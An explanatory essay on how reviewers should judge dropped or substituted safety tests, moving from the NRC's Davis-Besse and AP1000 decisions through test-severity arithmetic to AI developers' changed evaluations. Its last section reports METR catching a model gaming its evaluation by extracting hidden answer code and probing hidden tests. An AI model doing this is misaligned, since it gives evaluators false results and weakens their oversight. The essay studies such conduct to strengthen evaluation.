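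Meserve stressed above all that the staff had to judge whether a cracked nozzle was likely to break off between 31 December and 16 February. They agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern on that point, and the inspection found cracks of the size and type they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by the corrosion, which they hadn't known about.

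Neither side proved its point about cost. Meserve argued that the NRC considers the burden on a company only after it is satisfied about safety, and that the staff were satisfied. GAO found no evidence in the agency's records for or against the Inspector General's finding. Reducing unnecessary burden was one of the NRC's official goals. This goal is reasonable, but it makes motives hard to separate afterwards. An official who thinks a shutdown is unnecessary will describe the saving as a benefit of the decision, and may not know how much the saving influenced that view of the shutdown.

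The date itself made the pressure harder to resist. According to the Inspector General, 31 December had no scientific basis. The staff had chosen it to give owners about five months to arrange an inspection. They then had to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January, which they couldn't do because it wasn't. Someone could make the same argument for each further day. A reviewer can avoid this by requiring the company from the start to show why the reactor is safe until the new date.

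### Was the reasoning sound?

The staff's assessment of the cracks was fairly sound. They correctly predicted what an inspection would find, which is better evidence for their assessment than the fact that no nozzle broke off. Even if the true chance of losing a nozzle had been one in two a year, the reactor would have had about a 91% chance of running for seven weeks without losing one.

But Meserve used hindsight selectively. He credited the staff because the February inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks, yet called it unfair to judge them by the hole that the same inspection revealed. A fairer test is whether the staff could have thought of corrosion in November 2001 from the information the NRC already had.

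The corrosion at Davis-Besse could have been foreseen. In 1988, after two plants found serious corrosion on their vessel heads, the NRC asked owners to set up programmes to control it. An industry study had found that concentrated boric acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through Davis-Besse's head in about 20 months. In a 1994 internal memo, NRC staff recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but the agency did not treat this as urgent because some analyses suggested that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. The group of companies that owned reactors of this make had also assumed much slower corrosion than occurred at Davis-Besse. In 1999 the NRC cited Davis-Besse itself because boric acid had corroded bolts on a valve.

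No single person seems to have had all of this information. Headquarters staff were thinking about broken nozzles because Oconee had cracked nozzles. Their analysis of that risk was decent, but its scope was too narrow. If they had started by listing what an inspection of a clean vessel head could reveal, they would have had a fair chance of including missing steel.

### Should someone have checked the records?

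FirstEnergy was relying on its past inspections, which had been poor. Workers looked at the reactor head through 18 openings of five by seven inches, known as mouse-holes. For more than a decade the company had put off a modification that would have let them see properly, mainly because of its cost. During the refuelling shutdown in 2000, someone photographed rust-coloured boric acid on the head. The company's work orders and later reports recorded that workers had cleaned it off, but they had not.

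NRC officials pointed out that they must rely on companies for complete and accurate information, which the law requires companies to provide. That is a fair defence for routine paperwork, since a plant produces several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. But when a company offers old inspections as a reason to postpone a new one, those records become part of the safety case, and a reviewer should check them. Two NRC inspectors worked full time at Davis-Besse, and either could have asked for the photographs.

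Seeing the photographs might not have been enough, because a reviewer also has to know what a bad record looks like. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown them to one of the inspectors in 2000. The inspector didn't remember this, but told investigators that he would not have thought the rust significant. The regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the reactor head that year didn't know about the NRC's own warnings on boric acid.

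There were also maintenance logs and other records that the company had less reason to select. Maintenance logs are useful to a reviewer because they are not written to support an argument. Boric acid kept settling on the containment building's air coolers, and staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed to before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times and collected rust. The unexplained loss of water from the reactor rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC did not pursue it because the loss was well within the limit of one gallon a minute, but FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had been leaking only about 0.025 gallons a minute.

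In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC (2006) had already imposed the largest fine in its history, $5.45 million. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor with falsely assuring the NRC that past inspections were enough to keep the plant running safely until February, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006). Juries later convicted the two employees and acquitted the contractor.

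So the NRC's staff were partly deceived, which makes their crack analysis look more reasonable and their failure to look at the photographs look worse. A second inquiry by the Inspector General examined how the NRC had overseen the plant during that 2000 shutdown. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Inspector General Bell (2004) reported that the NRC had acknowledged an "institutional failure" on its part in its reply. The NRC has since given inspectors more training in spotting corrosion and leaks, and made it easier for reviewers to look up similar problems from the past. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions because it thought it already had enough.

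### A brittle wall and a written dissent

GAO could not judge whether the Davis-Besse decision was reasonable because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where officials made it. Those involved later gave different accounts. One had favoured ordering a shutdown because the data were too limited, others had relied largely on the risk estimate, and another had ignored the estimate. The staff's unanimity was therefore limited. Some had worried about letting the plant keep running, though none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off.

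When NRC staff disagreed about the AP1000's shield building nine years later, they left a much better record. The shield building, the outer wall around the steel containment vessel, protects the vessel from severe weather, blocks radiation and holds up the tank of emergency cooling water, as Power Magazine explains. Westinghouse had redesigned much of the wall as prefabricated modules, with concrete between two steel plates. In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that the company had not shown that parts of the building could withstand their design loads. The NRC expected the company to change the design and run tests.

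Westinghouse did both. In the tests, one type of module, which the company planned to use in much of the cylindrical wall, broke suddenly instead of bending first. John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, would not agree to an evaluation that accepted it. Under the agency's non-concurrence procedure, an employee can object in writing and managers have to answer. The NRC's *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* (2010) contains Ma's dissent against the "brittle structural module", the staff's response and his rebuttal.

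The staff relied on an analysis in which the loads on that part of the wall stayed below what the module could bear. If the analysis is right, the module won't break, so it doesn't matter much how it would break. Engineers routinely use brittle materials safely by keeping the loads on them low. Ma's objection matters if the analysis is wrong or an earthquake is stronger than anyone assumed, because an overloaded wall that shatters can't pass load to the parts around it the way one that bends can.

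So the test had revealed a way the wall could fail, and the calculation was meant to show that it would never fail that way. This was a stronger position than the NRC's at Davis-Besse, where the calculation left out the failure that mattered. But the argument depends almost entirely on the estimate of the loads. A reviewer who accepts it should want a larger margin than for a ductile wall, and should have someone other than the designer repeat the calculation.

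The staff kept to their conclusion despite Ma's objection, and the NRC certified the amended design at the end of 2011. Before certifying it, the NRC raised more questions about the shield building and demanded that Westinghouse prove it had "appropriately and completely documented the adequacy of the design", according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC*. Westinghouse replied that none of the issues affected safety. An NRC employee later challenged the building again through a second procedure, which provides for an independent review by three people, according to the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002*. In Britain, ONR also required more justification for the building's steel and concrete walls before it would accept the design.

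Because Ma's dissent was recorded, a later reviewer of the AP1000 can see what he objected to, how his colleagues answered and which assumption they disagreed about, apart from the figures that the NRC removed at Westinghouse's request. Anyone who learns something new about the loads on that wall will know which conclusion to reopen. The record doesn't prove that Ma was right, and in 2021 the NRC dismissed another of his dissents, about a different company's reactor building.

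### Questions for the reviewer

When a company offers a calculation or old records in place of an inspection, the reviewer should get written answers to these questions before agreeing:

- Does the calculation cover every failure that the inspection could have revealed? Ask someone who has done such inspections to list what they might find, including things they would notice only by accident, and mark which of them the calculation includes. Ask as well which of its inputs the inspection would have measured.
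- Has anyone independent seen the raw records? That means photographs, readings and logs, with a note of how much of the part the inspectors could actually see. The person checking should know the relevant kinds of damage and should compare the file with maintenance records that the company did not offer.
- Who gains from delay, and how much? Ask the company what an earlier shutdown would cost, and ask the reviewers what they would decide if it cost nothing. If the answer changes, the cost is doing some of the work of the safety argument. A suspicious motive can also change what a missing test is worth as evidence, which calls for some arithmetic.
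- Is dissent on file? Have each reviewer write down a view before the meeting that settles the matter, because people remember their doubts differently once they know how things turned out. The final record should state the best objection and the answer to it, and if nobody objected, it should name the people who were asked.

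## Work out how much confidence the missing test would have added

A reviewer who knows what a substitute leaves untested still has to judge how much the gap matters. Simple probability helps, mainly by showing which facts the judgment depends on. Reviewers seldom have measured figures, so the ones below are illustrative except where a named work supplies them.

### How many successes are enough

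Suppose a pump fails at random, on average once in every 100 starts. The chance that it gets through 299 starts in a row is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. So if a company runs 299 starts without a failure, either the pump fails less than 1% of the time or the company had a run of luck with less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

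A company that cuts the programme to 59 starts, also with no failures, can claim only that the failure rate is below 5%. The ten starts that the reactor company promised in the earlier example support only a claim that the rate is below about 26%. They can catch wiring or piping mistakes, but any claim about rare failures has to rest on the maker's records.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They report that a safety system that handles 4,602 demands without failing supports 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They point out that this assumes the testers recognise every failure and the test demands resemble real ones. The calculation also treats the trials as independent, so it would overstate what 300 starts on one warm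 afternoon show about starting in a power cut in January.

Testing can't provide enough evidence for the most demanding claims. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement that certain aircraft systems fail no more than once in a billion hours. To support that claim with 95% confidence by testing one system, a company would have to run it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

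### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives how much a test result should change an opinion. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems like the one under review are unsafe, and that the committed test passes 10% of the unsafe systems and 95% of the safe ones.

1. Of the 100 unsafe systems, 10 pass.
2. Of the 900 safe systems, 855 pass.
3. Altogether 865 systems pass, and 10 of those are unsafe.

chance that a system is unsafe after a pass = 10 ÷ 865 = 1.2%

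Now suppose the company offers a substitute that passes just as many safe systems but misses half of the unsafe ones. 50 unsafe systems pass along with the 855 safe ones, so the chance that a system that passes is unsafe is 50 ÷ 905, or 5.5%. The company can truthfully report a pass in both cases, but the committed test would have removed almost nine-tenths of the original risk, and the substitute removes less than half.

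The reviewer can also work out what the committed test would add after a system has passed the substitute. If the two tests miss faults independently, the committed test would fail about 88 of those 905 systems, of which about 45 would be unsafe and 43 would be false alarms. Only 0.6% of the systems that passed both tests would be unsafe. Each false alarm brings delay and expense, which helps explain why even a sincere company may resent the test. Whether the test is worth the delay and expense depends on how much harm an unsafe system would do.

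The same method gives the other results that this kind of review needs:

| What the reviewer knows | Unsafe systems remaining | Safe systems remaining | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test result yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Committed test passed | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Substitute passed | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Two independent substitutes passed | 25 | 812 | 3.0% |
| Two substitutes passed, but they miss the same faults | 50 | 855 | about 5.5% |
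| Company ran two independent substitutes and reports only that one passed | 75 | 898 | 7.7% |
| Company dropped the committed test | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Company dropped the committed test and a substitute passed | 20 | 86 | 19% |

Reviewers rarely know the numbers that go into such a table. The starting figure of 10% should come from the record of similar systems, but there may be only a handful of those, each a little different. To measure how many unsafe systems a test misses, someone has to run it on systems already known to be unsafe, and developers don't keep a collection of them. Engineers can sometimes plant faults, such as a valve that opens only halfway, but this measures only how well the test finds the faults they thought of planting.

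### Tests that share a blind spot

Companies often offer several small tests in place of a large one. Two substitutes that each miss half of the unsafe systems reduce the chance to 3.0% if they miss faults independently. If they miss the same faults, the second test adds almost nothing. The test reports could look identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out what the tests have in common. They might share a computer model, a supplier, an engineer's assumption or a single result, as when the NRC relied on one test at Sanmen for two approvals.

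Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much this matters for an imaginary piece of safety software. The claim that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 rests on two "legs": 4,602 tests without a failure, and a formal check that the software matches its specification. The test results could be misleading if the oracle (the testers' way of recognising a correct response) is wrong, as could the check if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright expected these two doubts to be linked, since someone who misunderstands what the software should do may get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

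In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5%. But the probabilities listed for that example imply that the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%). They expected the opposite, and their text describes the link as positive. Reversing the link in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the combined doubt to about 9%. In another example, where the link is positive, adding the formal check to the tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

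They also found that good results can lower confidence. In one case, an expert who is 99.6% confident in the claim sees 17,921 tests without a failure and becomes only 67% confident. The expert had expected the software to fail about once in 2,500 demands, which is good enough for the claim but should have produced about seven failures. Seeing none, the expert suspects that the oracle is missing failures, and a bad oracle also makes a bad specification more likely.

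Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold beliefs like these, but the suspicion is reasonable. When a test result is much cleaner than expected from the design, the reviewer should ask how the company knows its instruments would have shown a failure.

### Passes that the company chose to report

If a company runs two substitute tests and reports only that one passed, the reviewer is left with a 7.7% probability that the system is unsafe, which is worse than the 5.5% from a single test reported in full. The probability is higher because an unsafe system gets two chances to pass, and three-quarters of unsafe systems will pass at least one of the tests.

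The 7.7% chance that the system is unsafe is a weighted average of 3.0%, if the other test also passed, and 37%, if it failed. The reviewer can ask whether it passed, which takes much less work than running another test.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges evidence by its severity. A claim has passed a severe test if it very probably would not have passed had it been false (as explained in Rubin, 2025, *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*). In the example, an unsafe system would fail the committed test 90% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time. It would fail both of two independent substitutes only 25% of the time, so the finding that it passed at least one of them has a severity of 25%. Reviewers can compare these figures even if they disagree about how likely the system was to be unsafe before testing.

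Rubin gives a similar example from research. A scientist runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, and reports only the one that produced a finding. The chance of at least one false finding across the three tests is actually 14%, so the guaranteed severity drops from 95% to 86%.

Evidence chosen after seeing the results can still be strong. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, describes searching a whole database for someone whose DNA matches a criminal's. The searchers pick the match after checking everyone, but it is still strong evidence if the test almost never matches the wrong person. At Flamanville, Areva relied on the most carbon-rich specimens, a choice that did not favor its own case. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the company's selection gave an unsafe system a better chance of passing.

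Mayo disagrees with many Bayesian statisticians about a related case. Suppose a company keeps starting its pump until the record looks good, then stops and reports every start. On the Bayesian view she criticises, the record is exactly as strong as evidence as it would have been if the company had planned that number of starts. Mayo objects that a company free to stop whenever it likes is more likely to end with a misleadingly good record. A reviewer needn't settle this argument if the company fixes the number of starts beforehand and reports them all, because that should satisfy both sides.

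### Why did the company drop the test?

The decision to drop a test can itself be evidence that a system is unsafe. Suppose companies drop the committed test for 40% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of the original 1,000 systems, they drop it for 40 unsafe ones and 90 safe ones, so a reviewer who learns that the test was dropped should raise the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to 31%. If the system then passes a substitute test, the chance falls to 19%, which is still higher than the original 10%. If the reviewer instead insisted on the committed test and the system passed it, the chance would fall to about 4.5%.

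This can happen without dishonesty. For example, engineers who have seen a pump perform poorly in informal trials may be a little quicker to notice how expensive the official test would be.

The result depends on the ratio between the 40% and the 10%. If companies dropped the test equally often for safe and unsafe systems, the decision would not be evidence either way, and the 5.5% would stand. A financial motive can have this effect. FirstEnergy stood to save money by delaying the inspection at Davis-Besse whether or not its nozzles had cracked, so that motive alone was not evidence of cracks, though it was a reason to check the company's arguments more carefully.

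To measure the two rates, someone would need a complete list of dropped tests, including undisclosed ones, and would later have to learn which systems were unsafe. Reviewers don't have that information, but they can look at the timing and scope of the decision. A company that drops a test at all its plants because the only suitable laboratory has closed has given a reason that applies equally to good and bad plants. If it drops the test at one plant, a week after a rehearsal went badly, the reviewer should ask for the rehearsal data. A company that gives no reason should expect the reviewer to make a cautious guess.

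### When a departure makes the test better

Many psychologists now preregister their studies, publishing a plan for analysing the data before they collect it. They often need to change the plan. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that a change can lower or raise the severity of a test, and can also improve the validity of the conclusion, roughly how close it is to the truth. In his textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, he gives the example of a plan that didn't anticipate participants too drunk to do the task properly. Most researchers would think that excluding them makes the test more severe.

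Lakens lists five reasons for departing from a plan, and all of them could arise in the pump test:

| Reason | What might happen | Effect on severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A storm interrupts the seventh start, so the engineers repeat it | None, if they would have repeated a good start too |
| Error in the plan | The plan says 30 minutes where the safety argument needs 30 seconds, and the company corrects it | Raises it |
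| Missing information | The plan doesn't say when the clock starts, and the company picks the most flattering moment after seeing the times | Lowers it |
| Untested assumption proves wrong | The flow meter sticks at "full", so the engineers replace it | Raises it |
| Supporting theory proves wrong | Opening one switch was supposed to cut all power to the controls, but a second supply stays on, so the engineers cut both | Raises it |

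Because the meter was stuck, even a pump that never started would have passed the test as originally planned. Passing would therefore have been no evidence that the pump worked, and a reviewer who insisted on the promised test would have weakened the safety case.

Validity and severity can also conflict, as with the two slow starts that the reactor company blamed on cold oil. If the oil was colder than it could ever be in service, leaving those starts out gives a more accurate picture of the pump. But the company looked for an excuse only after the starts were slow, and it would probably have found one for a bad pump too.

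Rubin objects that nobody can calculate the severity of a plan that permits such repairs, because different data would have prompted different repairs, each offering another way to reach a false conclusion, and nobody knows how many ways there were. This does rule out an exact figure, but a reviewer can usually tell whether a particular change made the test easier to pass. For example, replacing a meter stuck at "full" can only make passing harder, while leaving out the slow starts makes it easier.

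### Reviewing without a full set of numbers

One way to handle an unknown starting figure is to ask an expert for a single belief and assume the worst about everything else. Bishop and colleagues developed this idea into a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. The expert has said nothing about the other 1%, so the method assumes that in that case the system fails every time:

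worst chance of failure on the next demand = (0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.01

An impressive-sounding opinion therefore guarantees only a failure rate no worse than one in 100 demands, and nearly all of that rate comes from the expert's 1% doubt. To guarantee a rate no worse than one in 1,000, the expert would have to be just over 99.9% confident.

A short test can greatly improve this worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case after further testing. For the same expert and 100 demands without a failure, its formula gives about one failure in 21,000 demands, because a system that always failed could not have handled even one. If the company cancels those 100 tests and offers a second expert's opinion instead, the reviewer loses the evidence that could have ruled out a system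 that always fails.

Salako and Muhammad describe the method's caution as "relative, not absolute". The method is cautious only about what the expert left unsaid, so if the 99% is too generous, the answer will be too. They also warn that small departures from independence between trials can make a large difference.

Another response to missing evidence is to claim less. When Britain was licensing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, the plan required its computerised protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware system, and the regulators accepted that figure. Extensive statistical testing later supported it, after the reactor had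 been licensed. Bishop and colleagues could not clearly establish how confident the assessors had been in either number.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Some safety researchers think such figures do more harm than good. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case, and that reviewers should also consider the case against the claim and the doubts that remain. Even Littlewood and Wright saw the surprising results of their own model as a strong warning against naive trust in such calculations. Readers who see "5.5%" in a report may also forget that it started as a guess.

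This is a good objection to approving a system because a calculation came out below some limit. It has less force against using the arithmetic to compare two tests. Here is the earlier comparison with very different starting figures:

| Chance that the system is unsafe before testing | After passing the committed test | After passing the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
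| 50% | 9.5% | 34% |

In every row, the substitute leaves about four or five times as much risk as the promised test would have, so reviewers who disagree about the starting figure can still roughly agree on the effect of the company's change. They do need some estimate of the share of unsafe systems each test misses. A reviewer who writes only that the substitute "provides adequate assurance" is also guessing at that share, but nobody can check the guess.

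The reviewer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to how accurate the substitute test must be. Suppose the regulator would accept a 2% chance that the system is unsafe. If the initial estimate of that chance is 10%, the substitute can miss at most 17% of unsafe systems. If the company's reasons for dropping the original test have raised the initial estimate to 31%, the substitute can miss only about 4%. The reviewer can then ask the company to show that the substitute meets this limit, for instance by running it on equipment with planted faults.

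## Apply the checks to AI developers' changed evaluations

AI developers have departed from their promised evaluations in much the same ways as the reactor company did with its diesel pump. But since a model supports a safety claim by failing the test, a weaker test or results from an older model will tend to make the new model look safer. Reviewers also have less evidence, because outsiders can seldom inspect the files and have to rely on published policies, system cards and spokespeople's answers to questions.

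### Google cites an older model's results

On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The launch announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model. Google also claimed gold-medal results on the written parts of the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. The announcement did not mention safety tests or name the underlying model.

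Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force at the time, committed Google to assessing the risks of a new frontier model when it first released the model to outsiders. Google would assess later versions again if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such a change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It did not have to repeat steps where a previous assessment was "still appropriate".

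The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

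A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results, so the spokesperson's first answer seems to have been wrong. It may have been an honest mistake, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, and the upgraded mode kept the old name.

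Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published with the new model, reports a full safety evaluation, done mostly in Deep Think mode. It concludes that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels (its term for capability thresholds). The model did pass the alert threshold, an earlier warning level, for cyberattack ability, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Its average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

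The card dates these results only to "February 2026". If Google ran the tests before 12 February, it kept its promise to assess the upgrade and published the evidence a week late. If it ran them afterwards, its customers spent up to a week using a model that Google had not fully assessed.

Google had handled an earlier version of Deep Think better. The Decoder reported that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. But late publication was not new. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, while saying it had tested the model before release.

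### The fine-tuned models OpenAI said it would test

To find out the most a model could do to help someone make a weapon, a developer can fine-tune a copy (train it further) on material such as laboratory protocols and then test it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that this was the strongest approach. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to it, and that there was little evidence OpenAI had followed through.

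His complaint came as OpenAI was shortening its tests. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI said that there was no agreed recipe for such fine-tuning and that its own methods were the best it could do.

OpenAI published a new version of its framework in the same month. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's objection that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote, "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Other safety experts praised the update for its clearer risk categories and attention to newer threats.

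OpenAI kept its commitment to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. That version shows what the model can already do, while a fine-tuned version shows what someone could train it to do with modest effort. How much this difference matters depends on who could retrain the model. Customers who use a model through OpenAI's service have limited ways to retrain it, but a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could retrain it freely.

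Outsiders couldn't settle Adler's complaint because it concerned missing evidence. If a system card contains no result from a fine-tuned version, OpenAI may not have run the test, or may have run it and left out the result. A reviewer should ask OpenAI to state plainly whether it ran the test.

Later in 2025, OpenAI did run tests of this kind on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tuned them to be dangerous in biology and hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the method and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations.

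Some of those recommendations show how much a fine-tuning test depends on details. The ProtocolQA evaluation tests how well a model understands laboratory protocols. METR wanted the training material to resemble the test more closely, so OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. METR also asked for checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. METR wanted to see how the biology and hacking results changed as the models got more computing time, but OpenAI published this for only one evaluation.

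OpenAI ran the promised test where the need was most obvious, which weakens any claim that the test is impractical for its other models. OpenAI could still argue that those models don't need the test because few people can retrain them, but its safety claim would then depend on keeping the weights secure.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and varied outside testing. Those are real improvements, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether OpenAI ran any particular test it had promised.

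### When a test wears out

Once every new model scores near the top of an evaluation, the evaluation can no longer support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. High scores may not show that the model has the ability either, because the test is easier than the real task.

Anthropic described this problem in biology when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not think the passes were a strong argument that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

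Anthropic's tests of AI research ability changed in the same way. One of its thresholds was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. When the automated tests could no longer distinguish one model from the next, Anthropic turned to surveys of its own staff, which it reported in system cards from late 2025 on.

People who use a model all day will know if it loses track of a project after a week or needs someone to notice its mistakes. A short coding test would reveal neither problem, so in this respect the survey addresses the question more directly than the test it replaced.

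The survey's main weakness is shared bias, not sample size. The people surveyed work for the same company, often hold shares in it, and know that a "yes" could delay the release. They may also share a mistaken idea of what counts as doing a researcher's job. Asking more of them does little to correct a bias they share, and even a small sample can pick up a minority view. If a fifth of the staff thought that a model had crossed the threshold, a random survey of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

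Anthropic could make such surveys more convincing at little expense. Before the model is ready, the company could decide the wording and how many "yes" answers would trigger safeguards. It could then collect the answers anonymously and publish all of them. Staff could also list the research tasks they gave the model in the past month and say which ones it finished without help. Outsiders could compare these lists between models more easily than they could compare opinions. If managers follow up with anyone whose answer surprised them, they should question the reassuring answers as well as the worrying ones.

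Google wrote a similar substitute into its framework in advance. When it assesses its models' ability to do AI research, it may use information about how much they speed up its own research. It reasoned that no other group was likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google, so its own experience would be a fair guide to what others could achieve. In the 2025 version, Google could also use that information instead of evaluation scores to set the alert threshold for AI research.

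Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) extends this flexibility by letting Google draw on expert assessments and other information when it sets the alert threshold for any of its critical capability levels. This may be unavoidable as tests become less informative, but it means an outsider with all the scores may still be unable to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

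### Assume the danger

If a developer can't show that a model is below a threshold, it can apply the safeguards meant for models above that threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, the stricter of its two defined sets of safeguards, though it had not established this. These safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check what users type and what the model writes and block material that could help someone make a weapon.

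OpenAI anticipated the same problem. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" level in biology, according to Fortune (2025). The next month OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause serious biological harm. In February 2026 it also took a precautionary approach to cyberattack risk with GPT-5.3-Codex, though critics disputed whether it had applied every safeguard its framework required. Google also took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think while it was still assessing how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

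This is often the safer course because wrongly leaving out safeguards can cost far more than applying them unnecessarily. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million in staff time and lost business, and releasing a truly dangerous model without them would do $500 million of harm on average. If the safeguards would prevent four-fifths of that harm, they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2.5% (10 ÷ 400). These figures are invented, but with any large difference in costs, leaving the safeguards out would require very strong evidence of safety, which a worn-out test can't provide.

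The assumption also reduces the pressure on the evaluators, because a company that has already decided to apply the safeguards has less reason to hope for a low score.

However, the reviewer still needs test results, but for the safeguards. If Anthropic says that a model is safe because classifiers block dangerous answers, someone has to try hard to get past the classifiers. If a developer drops a test of the model and then tests its safeguards only lightly, its safety evidence is still incomplete.

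Not every developer can use this approach, either. OpenAI couldn't rely on it for gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train its refusals away and run it without a classifier. OpenAI therefore had to find out how dangerous the models could become. Anthropic also doubts that the approach will work at higher capability levels, because some of the necessary safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement alone.

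A developer that assumes its model has passed a danger threshold and stops testing won't know how far past the threshold the model is. The next threshold may require safeguards the developer hasn't built, so it should keep running harder tests even when the results wouldn't change the current release.

### Cheating, and a failed pass mark

A test score also depends on what the scorer counts as success. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measurement uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

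METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
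|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, so METR did not pick a convenient score after seeing the results. It considered none of the three figures robust. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have placed GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, without knowing how heavily the estimate depended on the rule about cheating.

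A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong for a particular question. METR's rule suits someone who wants to know whether a model can do honest work, because a program that fools the grader is useless to a customer. It is less cautious as a measure of danger, because a model that cheated on a long task might also have been able to complete it honestly, and finding a hidden answer takes skills that are useful for hacking.

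Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't solve this, because METR would then have no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of its estimated range would also be more than five years of full-time work.

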